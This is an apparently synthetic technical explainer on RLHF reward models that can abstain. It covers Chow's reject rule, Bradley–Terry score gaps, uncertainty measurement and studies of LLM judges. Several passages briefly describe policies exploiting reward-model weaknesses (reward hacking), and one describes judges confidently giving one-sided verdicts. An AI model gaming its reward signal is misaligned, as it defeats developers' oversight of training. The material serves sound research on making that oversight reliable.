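# Reward models that can abstain, and what abstention means for oversight

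## Reward models and the option to abstain

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system during training, standing in for human judgement. Developers rely on reward models because people cannot grade every response a language model produces in training. They usually use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) credits RLHF with a central part in the development of models such as InstructGPT. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

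An ordinary reward model scores every response it receives, including responses unlike anything in its training data and pairs of responses on which people would split evenly. The training procedure gives these scores the same weight as reliable ones. A reward model that can abstain withholds its score when the score is likely to be wrong. The case then goes to another judge, or the training procedure substitutes another value for the missing score. An engineer first worked out the mathematics of abstaining in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and computer scientists have since studied it as the "reject option".

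### How a policy learns from comparisons

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses written by people. Demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct response to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the next stage collects comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer.

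Developers then fit the reward model to many such choices. They typically take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

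P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A reward model used to give the probability that people prefer one response to another is called a preference model.

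The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability unchanged, so comparison data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. A score of 1.5 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm raises the probability of the responses with higher scores. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update. Left to itself, this process can carry the policy far from where it began and into responses that exploit weaknesses of the reward model without being any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The quantity to maximise is

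average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response the deduction is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. With β = 0.1, a response that is now ten times as probable as under the reference policy loses 0.23 from its reward.

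That deduction depends only on distance. A response whose score is two points too high loses the same 0.23 as one with an accurate score, and still comes out well ahead. The penalty therefore slows exploitation of a faulty reward model but doesn't show which scores are wrong. Abstention is an attempt to provide some of that information.

### Chow's rule

A model with a reject option has two parts, a predictor and a selection rule. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a function assigns each case a confidence score, and the model outputs the classifier's answer if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. In a preference model, the predictor picks the response that people would prefer, and the selection rule determines whether that verdict is safe enough to use.

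Rabanser and Papernot trace the definition to C. K. Chow, who was working on character recognition at the Burroughs Corporation in 1957. Chow's machine had to identify a printed character from an electrical signal distorted by worn type and noisy components. It could either name a character or reject the signal. Each decision carried a loss, which was largest for a misreading, smaller for a rejection and smallest for a correct reading, and the machine was to take the decision with the lowest expected loss. Chow proved that, when all errors count equally, a rule of this form makes the fewest errors possible at any given rejection rate. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 successor.

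The 1970 version is short enough to derive in a few lines. Let a correct verdict cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c. If the verdict is right with probability p, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Abstention is therefore the cheaper choice exactly when

1 − p > c

that is, when the chance of error exceeds the cost of abstaining. With two options to choose from, the likelier one has a probability of at least one half, so the chance of error never passes 0.5, and a model facing a cost of 0.5 or more should always answer. Below that cost the rule also gives a ceiling. Every verdict that survives has an error chance of at most c, and so the error rate among the surviving verdicts cannot exceed c either.

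Rejection discards correct answers along with wrong ones. In one of Chow's examples, two equally common classes overlap, and the better guess anywhere in the overlap is wrong one time in three. The overlap holds three eighths of all cases, so a machine that rejects them avoids errors on one eighth of the total but gives up correct answers on two eighths. Rejecting them is worthwhile if the penalty for a rejection is less than a third of the penalty for an error. If the penalty is higher than that, the rule rejects nothing.

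### The abstention band on the reward gap

For a preference model the chance of error follows directly from the Bradley–Terry formula. The verdict goes to the response with the higher score, and it is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|gap|), where |gap| is the size of the reward gap regardless of sign. Setting this above c and rearranging gives the rule in its most usable form. The preference model abstains when

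|r(A) − r(B)| < ln((1 − c) / c)

The limit is ln 4, or 1.39, at c = 0.2. It rises to ln 9, or 2.20, at c = 0.1 and to 4.60 at c = 0.01. As the penalty for abstaining falls, the model abstains on a wider range of gaps.

Suppose a preference model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1.1 and the Zuma answer −0.9. The gap of 2.0 translates into an 88% chance that people prefer the Ramaphosa answer. With c = 0.2, a verdict has an expected loss of 0.12, compared with 0.2 for abstaining, so the model gives a verdict. Now suppose the competing answer also names Ramaphosa but omits the advice to check recent sources, and scores 0.3. The gap shrinks to 0.8 and the probability to 69%. A verdict would have an expected loss of 0.31, so the model abstains, which lowers the expected loss by 0.11. If c falls to 0.1, the model abstains even on the comparison with the Zuma answer, because the gap of 2.0 is below the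 2.20 needed for a verdict.

In 1970, Chow derived the same logarithm for two classes whose measurements follow bell curves of equal width. His rule rejects any measurement within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two averages, and that distance is proportional to ln(1/c − 1), which equals ln((1 − c)/c). The results agree because Chow's rule, with two classes, is always a limit on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and under Bradley–Terry the reward gap is the log-odds.

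The rule can't be applied directly in RLHF, because the training algorithm uses the reward of a single response, while the band applies to a pair. To use the band, developers need a second response to the same prompt, either another sample from the policy or a fixed reference response. A limit on the raw score would not work, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

### Where the premises fail

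The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, the penalty for abstaining is known, and whoever decides the cases the model abstains on gets them right.

Calibration means that verdicts given with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time. If a preference model's gaps are twice as wide as they should be, a gap of 2.0 corresponds to log-odds of 1.0, and the verdict is wrong 27% of the time instead of 12%. With c = 0.2, the rule accepts that verdict even though abstaining would have a lower expected loss. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Chow's 1970 method for computing the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without identifying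 any errors, also depends on calibration. With miscalibrated probabilities, it gives the wrong error rate, and nothing in the rejection counts would reveal the mistake.

If a preference model is uniformly overconfident, developers can easily correct it by checking its score gaps against fresh human comparisons and dividing them all by a constant. But this leaves the order of the gaps unchanged, so the model still abstains first on the comparison with the smallest gap. Rabanser and Papernot found on vision and language benchmarks that this kind of rescaling improves calibration but does little for the quality of selection, since it rarely changes which cases rank as more trustworthy. If a model gives wrong verdicts with gaps of 4 and right ones with gaps of 1, it needs a different measure of confidence, because no constant will fix the order.

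RLHF strains calibration more than the other two premises. The reward model learns from responses written by earlier models. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so responses late in training differ from those used to measure calibration. Rabanser and Papernot treat such a shift in the data as a source of loss separate from bad ranking, and conclude that it calls for training methods designed to withstand it. A small gap in scores also indicates only ambiguity, which arises when the responses are close or people disagree. When a case is unlike the training data (novelty), the reward model can produce a large gap and still be wrong.

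The cost c is rarely known either. In Chow's general formula, c is how much more a rejection costs than a correct answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. For a machine that reads characters, both differences can be measured in money. In RLHF, the reviewer's time has a price, but the harm from one wrong reward depends on what the policy learns from it. An error on a single comparison matters far less than the same error on every prompt of a certain type.

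Some errors are also more serious than others. Chow allowed for this in 1957, observing that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine. Suppose response A contains dangerous instructions and B is a polite refusal. The loss is 5 for wrongly preferring A, 1 for wrongly preferring B, and 0.2 for abstaining. To minimize expected loss, the preference model should abstain whenever its probability that A is better lies between 20% and 96%, which corresponds to r(A) − r(B) between −1.39 and 3.18. A single symmetric threshold for all comparisons cannot produce this range, because preferring A requires much stronger support than preferring B.

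Human reviewers can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent between annotators. If a reviewer errs on a tenth of the abstained cases, those errors add to the expected loss from abstaining, so the abstention band should narrow.

### Thresholds and trained rejectors

Chow's rule works on a finished model. The developer trains a predictor in the ordinary way, then picks a confidence measure and sets a threshold. Developers can instead train the predictor and the rejector together. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) sorts the designs by how much the two parts share. A separated rejector filters cases before they reach the predictor. It works with any predictor, but without access to the predictor's output it can usually detect only novelty. A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output, as the band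 on the reward gap does, and is only as good as the confidence measure it uses. An integrated rejector is part of the predictor, so training can tune both to the same goal, but this requires a new learning algorithm.

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds abstention into the classifier by treating each case as a horse race. A classifier with m classes gets one extra output for money held in reserve. The network divides its stake between the classes and the reserve. The correct class pays out at fixed odds, the reserve is returned unchanged, and training maximises the average logarithm of the remaining wealth. The odds must lie between 1 and m, because below 1 the best strategy is never to bet, and above m it is always to bet everything. For a preference model, which has two classes, the odds would have to lie between 1 and 2. The size of the reserve serves as the rejection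 score, and the developer can choose the threshold after training.

Reports on such methods have been favourable. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes a network with a built-in reject option that had lower error on image classification than two methods that apply a threshold to an already trained network. This held at several levels of coverage, the share of cases on which a model does not abstain. The natural interpretation is that the network had learned to choose better which cases to reject.

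A table in *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) gives reason to doubt that reading for two other jointly trained methods. It compares methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and includes a row for 100% coverage, where the models never abstain and differences can only come from the predictor. In that row, the paper's own method misclassifies 6.05% of images and *Deep Gamblers* 6.12%, against 6.79% for a plain network. At 95% coverage, the error rate is 3.37% for self-adaptive training and 4.55% for a plain network that abstains when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Self-adaptive training therefore makes about 1.1 fewer errors per hundred images at that coverage, but it already made 0.74 fewer before rejecting anything. Roughly two thirds of its advantage thus comes from better classification. The remaining third comes from better rejection,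 so joint training did help the model learn to abstain, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

The same thing has turned up in language models that learn to decline questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sets of factual questions. It compared TruthRL, which trains the policy to abstain, with a confidence threshold applied to the answers of the untrained starting model, adjusted so that both answered the same share of questions. At a fixed share, a model can lower its error rate only by giving fewer wrong answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. The threshold used a strong confidence measure that samples ten further answers and checks how far their meanings disagree. Of the questions the threshold withheld, the starting model would have got 84.6% wrong, and for TruthRL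 the figure was 84.3%. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, and all of that advantage came from better answers, a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred questions answered.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a confidence threshold afterwards. When a small classifier reading the model's internal activations measured confidence, this method's average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three abstention-training methods at matched coverage. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but the classifier still worked because the researchers refitted it after training.

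These experiments concern image classifiers and question answering, but it is fairly safe to infer that the findings apply to reward models, since the arithmetic that separates the two sources of improvement is the same for any predictor. If a reward model trained with a built-in reject option makes fewer errors, the developer should compare it with an equally accurate reward model that uses a simple threshold before crediting the reject option. A threshold is also easier to adjust, because the developer can change one number when the price of review changes, without changing the reward model.

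### What abstention is not

Several other things in RLHF resemble a reward model's abstention, and some of them go by the same name.

A tie is a judgement that two responses are equally good, and a judge can be certain of it. Preference datasets often exclude ties. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, compared 3,600 pairs of answers to legal questions by a fixed set of criteria and discarded the ties, which left 1,220 pairs. A reward model trained on such data can register a tie only as a score gap near zero, which also results when the model has learned nothing relevant to the pair. A model that abstains whenever the gap is near zero therefore abstains in both cases, although a reviewer can add missing knowledge only when the model lacks it, not when the responses are tied.

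A low score is still a judgment. If the policy answers "Jacob Zuma" and the reward model returns −0.9 where other answers get 1.1, training makes that answer less probable, and the reward model may be right. When the reward model abstains, it returns no number, but the training algorithm needs one. Substituting zero would heavily penalize the response if ordinary responses score around 5.

A policy can also abstain by answering "I don't know", which the reward model scores like any other response. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A policy that would be right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 for answering, so declining is better when p is below one half. This is Chow's rule again, applied to the policy's knowledge of the question instead of the reward model's knowledge of the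 response. In theory, raising the reward for declining to 0.5 should move this threshold to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 25%. But when Zhang and colleagues trained separate policies with these three rewards for declining, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings.

Reward models that can abstain are most easily confused with reward models that give high scores to "I don't know". Franzone and colleagues train the second kind. They pair each legal question with ten retrieved passages, and in half of their set-ups they remove the passage that contains the answer. For those questions, a response stating that the context is insufficient ranks above any attempt to answer. For example, if the question asks what sentence the accused received and no passage mentions one, a successfully trained reward model scores a refusal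 to answer well above an invented five years in prison. The reward model itself has not abstained, because it has scored both responses. It can also be wrong, for instance by preferring the refusal when one of the passages does state the sentence. A reward model with a reject option would not judge the pair if it were unsure whether the passages settle the question.

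## Kinds of uncertainty and how a reward model measures them

Chow's rule uses only the chance that a verdict is wrong, not the reason it might be wrong. The reason matters because developers often defer abstained cases, which means passing them to another judge, either a person or a stronger AI model. A stronger judge may do much better if the reward model's training data lacked similar responses, but it cannot predict people's choice any better if they split evenly between the two responses.

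### Ambiguity and novelty

Let q be the share of people who prefer response A to response B. A judge given the exact value of q would side with the majority, but would still disagree with a randomly chosen person with probability equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. This uncertainty is ambiguity, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Novelty, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about q itself. Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, but they can give very different values of q for a pair of responses unlike any in that set.

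The two kinds of doubt add up. Let Y be 1 if a randomly chosen person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of that under one plausible setting of the parameters. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring a reward model's uncertainty, gives the standard decomposition:

variance of Y = variance of p across settings + average of p(1 − p)

The variance of p across plausible settings measures novelty, and the average of p(1 − p) measures ambiguity. Suppose every plausible setting gives p = 0.5. The total is then 0.25, all of it ambiguity. If half the settings instead give 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but novelty makes up 0.2025 of it. A rule based on the average probability treats these two cases alike, although deferral could settle only the second. Entropy has the same problem. *Decomposing LLM-Judge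 Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) shows that the entropy of a judge's predicted labels is exactly the sum of a novelty term and an ambiguity term, so ranking cases by entropy mixes the two.

A model that is too simple for its task makes another kind of error. Hendrickx and colleagues classify these errors as ambiguity because more data of the same kind doesn't remove them. For deferral, though, they belong with novelty, because a more capable model removes them. They are also harder to detect than novelty, since all the plausible settings of an over-simple model can make the same mistake, so their predictions don't vary.

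### Four hard cases

Two equally good poems seem to be a pure case of ambiguity. If readers split evenly, no judge can predict the next reader's choice better than a coin toss. It is hard to tell such a pair from one that the reward model merely scores as equal. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) assembled 1,800 pairs of creative texts of similar length and correctness, keeping a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text. Four conventional reward models picked that text 52.7% of the time on average, barely above chance. A reward model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 92% on the English poems. The poetry scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 poem pairs, and two other reasoning models reached only 57% and 63% across the English genres. Still, one model detected preferences that the conventional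 ones had almost entirely missed.

*LitBench* (2025), another test of creative writing, compared trained reward models with LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare or grade responses. The leading judges' agreement with people was in the 70% range, smaller judges agreed with people 56–60% of the time, and reward models trained on creative writing agreed more often than either. So some apparent ambiguity about taste comes from a weak reward model. Deferral can help in those cases, but not when readers are evenly divided over a pair.

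A value question can divide annotators even when the two responses are very different. For example, one prompt asked what concepts the model would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one response refused while the other complied enthusiastically. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reports diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. A stronger judge cannot settle a dispute about values by knowing more facts. The LLM judge tested in the paper nevertheless picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs in the first dataset, about as often as when annotators agreed. When one response complied and the other refused, it preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Deferring to this judge would replace a split among people with the judge's bias. The developer needs to decide how the policy should behave when people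 disagree.

Some split votes have causes other than a clash of values. Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements from two datasets by hand and found that 14% in one and 24% in the other involved errors in the responses. Annotators can miss such errors or weigh them differently, and a careful judge could catch the missed ones. About a fifth of the disagreements involved an underspecified prompt, where the best remedy may be to ask the user what they meant.

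A reward model's uncertainty about a proof in an unfamiliar field comes mostly from the unfamiliarity, since the proof is either valid or not and a mathematician in the field can usually tell. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if the next judge has the necessary expertise. More training data would also help, but only if it came from people able to check such proofs. Labels from annotators who can't follow the argument would teach the model what looks convincing, which would lower its measured uncertainty without improving its judgments.

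A response in a style absent from the training data, such as medical advice written as a dialogue, can involve both kinds of uncertainty. The unfamiliar style may distort the reward model's score for the content, an error that a better judge can correct. The hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can detect small differences in content despite differences in style. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 46.6% on this part for a leading reward model and 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a judge. Even after the content is judged correctly, people may disagree about whether they like the style, and deferring to a better judge doesn't resolve that disagreement.

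### Why a single score has no definite uncertainty

It would be convenient to attach an uncertainty to each response's score, because reinforcement learning rewards responses one at a time. Under Bradley–Terry this doesn't work, because comparisons leave the absolute level of the scores undetermined, and that level can be different for every prompt. Consider three reward models that score the same two responses:

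| | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Model 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 73% |
| Model 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |

Models 1 and 2 differ by five points on response A, and the standard deviation of their two scores is 3.5. An abstention rule based on that spread would treat the score as highly uncertain. Yet the two models make the same prediction about the comparison, and no amount of comparison data could show which model's scores are right. Models 1 and 3 give response A the same score but predict opposite outcomes for the comparison. The spread of scores on a single response can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real disagreement.

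Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the median or minimum score of several reward models meaningless. They add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, so the penalty is smallest when the scores add up to zero. For Model 1 this means subtracting 1.5 from both scores, and for Model 2 it means subtracting 6.5. Both models then give 0.5 to A and −0.5 to B, which removes the false disagreement. But the penalty only sets the zero point of the scale. It adds no information about quality, since two excellent responses and two terrible ones can both end up at 0.5 and −0.5. It also acts only on the training pairs, so the constants may drift apart again on unfamiliar prompts, where developers most need the disagreement signal.

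It is safer to measure the uncertainty of the gap between two responses' scores, because the constant cancels out. Xu and colleagues train a preference model on pairs for this reason. They note that scores for single responses don't have this problem when people have rated each response on a scale, but that such ratings are scarcer than comparisons.

### What each signal detects

The reward gap used in the abstention band is the easiest signal to compute. In practice, a small gap indicates ties but not disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that gaps shrank on ties. One model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% where annotators shared a preference, and 66% where most of them called a tie. Where annotators were divided, the gaps were similar to those for shared preferences. Zhang and colleagues measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that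 a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote made little difference.

Reward models that predict a distribution did better. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each response and is trained to match the full distribution of votes. It flags a pair of responses when their means are close relative to the predicted spreads, and its AUROC was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. Another version predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5, and its AUROC reached 0.65. A reward model can therefore learn to detect divided opinion to some extent, but only if the training data preserve the minority votes.

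To detect novelty with an ensemble, the developer trains several reward models that differ in their random starting point or training sample, computes the gap under each, and takes the standard deviation. Suppose five models give gaps of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.16. Another pair gets −1, 0, 3, 4 and 4, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.3. The models give similar gaps for pairs close to the training data because they have to fit the same comparisons. Further away, the training data doesn't force them to agree, so a wide spread suggests that the pair is novel. Some training methods subtract this spread from the reward as a penalty.

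The method fails when all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost identical. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different responses more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Models with the same pretraining gave inflated scores to the responses the others chose, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning misses errors that came from pretraining. Varying the pretraining helps, but it takes much more compute and some errors remain.

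Bayesian approximations estimate the same quantity with a single reward model. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) use the Laplace approximation in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. After training the reward model normally, they compute the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Inverting the matrix gives the spread of parameter values that remain plausible. The matrix would be far too large for a whole language model, so they compute it only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters.

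Training comparisons increase the curvature of the loss in the directions they cover. If the prior contributes a curvature of 1 in one direction and 400 training pairs each add 0.25, the total is 101, and the standard deviation of the corresponding parameter is 1/√101, or about 0.10. In a direction that no training pair covers, the standard deviation stays at 1, so a novel pair that differs in that direction gets a wide margin of error on its reward gap. The calculation works best on the difference between the two responses' internal representations, because anything they share cancels out. Xu and colleagues use a Gaussian-process preference model for a similar purpose. But if the underlying language model represents a strange response in the same way as a familiar one, a calculation on the final layer alone will miss the novelty.

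An LLM judge can also give a confidence figure. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two ways of getting one on 490 pairs of responses. Asking the judge for a probability gave an average calibration error of 0.12, and reading the probability of the output token gave 0.27. Where the token probability for response A averaged 98%, A was the better response only 61% of the time. The stated probabilities were less overconfident. Where they averaged 88%, A was better 76% of the time.

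Such confidence, whether stated or computed, may not even help rank verdicts by how likely they are to be right. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which tested judgements of search relevance, one judge's average confidence was 0.979 when right and 0.964 when wrong. Swapping the order of the two texts produced contradictory verdicts on between about 24% and 45% of pairs, and in around three quarters of those cases confidence exceeded 0.95 both times. Swapping the order is therefore a useful check in its own right. Other methods prompt the judge to imitate several annotators and measure how much the imitations agree.

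Confidence figures also mix ambiguity with novelty. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* tested this by having a judge assess dice for which the researchers knew both the bias and the disagreement exactly. The judge's stated confidence did not predict its error, but a small regression fitted to labels already collected separated ambiguity from novelty. On a set of real human disagreements, ranking cases by the novelty component made better use of a labelling budget than ranking by total uncertainty, but no better than a simple rule based on counts.

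### The RewardUQ comparison

Most studies of uncertainty in reward models use a single method, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* tests four methods under common conditions. The first is an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model. The second is an ensemble of LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of extra parameters that modify every layer. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and treats the runs as an ensemble. The fourth is a Bayesian final layer like the one described above.

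The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They started from general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from versions already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Because of cost, they used the adapter and dropout methods only on models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

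Each method gives every response a score and a margin of error. A verdict counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. In its simplest form, the ranking measure is the share of correct verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident. If 40 of 100 correct verdicts and 2 of 10 wrong ones are confident, the result is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The main comparison uses a variant that also gives some credit for accuracy.

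The Bayesian final layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it was already a reward model, but the adapter and dropout methods did better than those two when training began from a general-purpose model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. A developer with a good reward model can therefore reasonably add a Bayesian layer, which takes little compute, before trying an ensemble, which takes more.

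The benchmark has some limits as a guide to designing an abstention rule. All four methods measure novelty, so the results provide little evidence about detecting divided opinion. Each interval is for a single response's score, and even with centred scores the intervals don't account for shared errors that cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. All the methods had calibration errors below 0.01 for their bounds, but this measure penalises a bound only when the true frequency falls outside it, so very wide intervals would also score well. The study didn't test any method in a training loop, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates stay useful once a policy starts to produce responses that exploit the reward model.

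### Missing and conflicting evidence

A judge may also have reason to abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the question. This differs from novelty because the topic can be familiar, and from ambiguity because people may all agree that the evidence is inconclusive. Finding more documents can fix a lack of evidence, but it doesn't necessarily help when the evidence conflicts, because the judge already has evidence for both sides.

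*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether LLM judges withhold a one-sided verdict in such cases. The judges assessed claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, using evidence selected by human annotators. For each claim, the judges could answer that the evidence supported it, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The sample had 150 claims with conflicting evidence, 35 with insufficient evidence and 100 with a clear answer. The instructions strongly favoured caution. They listed four situations that called for the "conflicting" verdict, prohibited reducing mixed evidence to a refutation, and included three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

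A majority vote of three judges still produced a one-sided verdict on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). One of these was the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence included a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel's verdict was "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu then tested four newer judges individually, and also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts. The table shows the share of claims that received a one-sided verdict.

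| Judge | Conflicting evidence, cautious instructions | Insufficient evidence, cautious instructions | Conflicting evidence, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% |

Detailed instructions helped a great deal, but many verdicts were still one-sided, and only some of these occurred because the judge failed to notice the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. Of the two judges that passed validity checks set in advance, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They reported a conflict in only 7.5% and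 11.6%, respectively, of the clear claims they had judged correctly. The judges could detect the conflict when asked, although this doesn't prove that they had represented it while reaching their original verdicts.

A confidence threshold removes few of these errors without also removing correct verdicts. The panel's average confidence was 0.902 on its 28 one-sided verdicts about conflicting claims and 0.933 on its 78 correct verdicts about clear ones. A threshold of 0.90 withholds 12 of the 28 errors and 13 of the 78 correct verdicts. The panel was well calibrated on clear claims, so ordinary overconfidence does not explain the errors. Its confidence measured how strongly it favoured one direction over the other, and refutation can be much stronger than support even when a real exception remains. Chow's rule fails here because the probability it receives does not measure whether a one-sided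 verdict is justified.

Token probabilities didn't help either. In a run with gpt-oss-120b, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens in any of the 57 cases where the judge wrongly gave a one-sided verdict. The judge wrote its reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning had already determined the answer.

A separate check of the evidence catches some errors that confidence misses. Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the panel's three models, split each claim into parts and flag any part with mixed evidence, independently of the panel's verdict. It flagged 13 of the panel's 28 errors, but also 21 of the 100 clear claims. Asking judges to list the evidence on each side before deciding reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four newer judges. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts but 11 more false reports of conflict, so much of the gain came from the model using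 the "conflicting" label more freely.

The error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. Two people reviewed 20 claims in a trial round and agreed on 10. One would have kept the "conflicting" verdict for three claims and the other for two, with no overlap. The full review never took place. The study also tested fact-checkers, not reward models, but a reward model could make the same mistake when comparing a one-sided answer with one that reports the conflict. If it did, it would train the policy to leave out exceptions.

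Judges can also abstain too readily. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system answered "not enough information" although the annotators considered the evidence decisive. In 15 cases the judge itself abstained, sometimes because no passage stated the refutation outright. For example, the annotators accepted that a film described as science fiction is not horror, while the judge required a passage that said so. In the other 18 the judge reached a verdict, but a later rule overrode it. The final output was the same either way, so the researchers could tell the two apart only by recording the verdict before and after the rule.

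## Coverage, error and guarantees of agreement with people

Chow's rule gives the best confidence threshold only if the developer has calibrated probabilities and knows how bad abstaining is compared with making an error. Otherwise, the developer can measure how the error rate changes with coverage on cases that people have labelled, or choose a tolerable error rate and look for the lowest threshold that stays within it.

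### Risk–coverage curves

Suppose people have labelled N comparisons, and a preference model has produced a verdict and a confidence score for each. The model accepts a comparison, meaning that it doesn't abstain, if the confidence reaches the threshold t. Then

coverage(t) = accepted comparisons / N

selective risk(t) = accepted comparisons with a wrong verdict / accepted comparisons

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. In this example, ten comparisons are sorted from most to least confident, and the verdicts at ranks 6, 9 and 10 are wrong. The last column shows the risk if the three errors had been at ranks 8, 9 and 10.

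| Accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14.3% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

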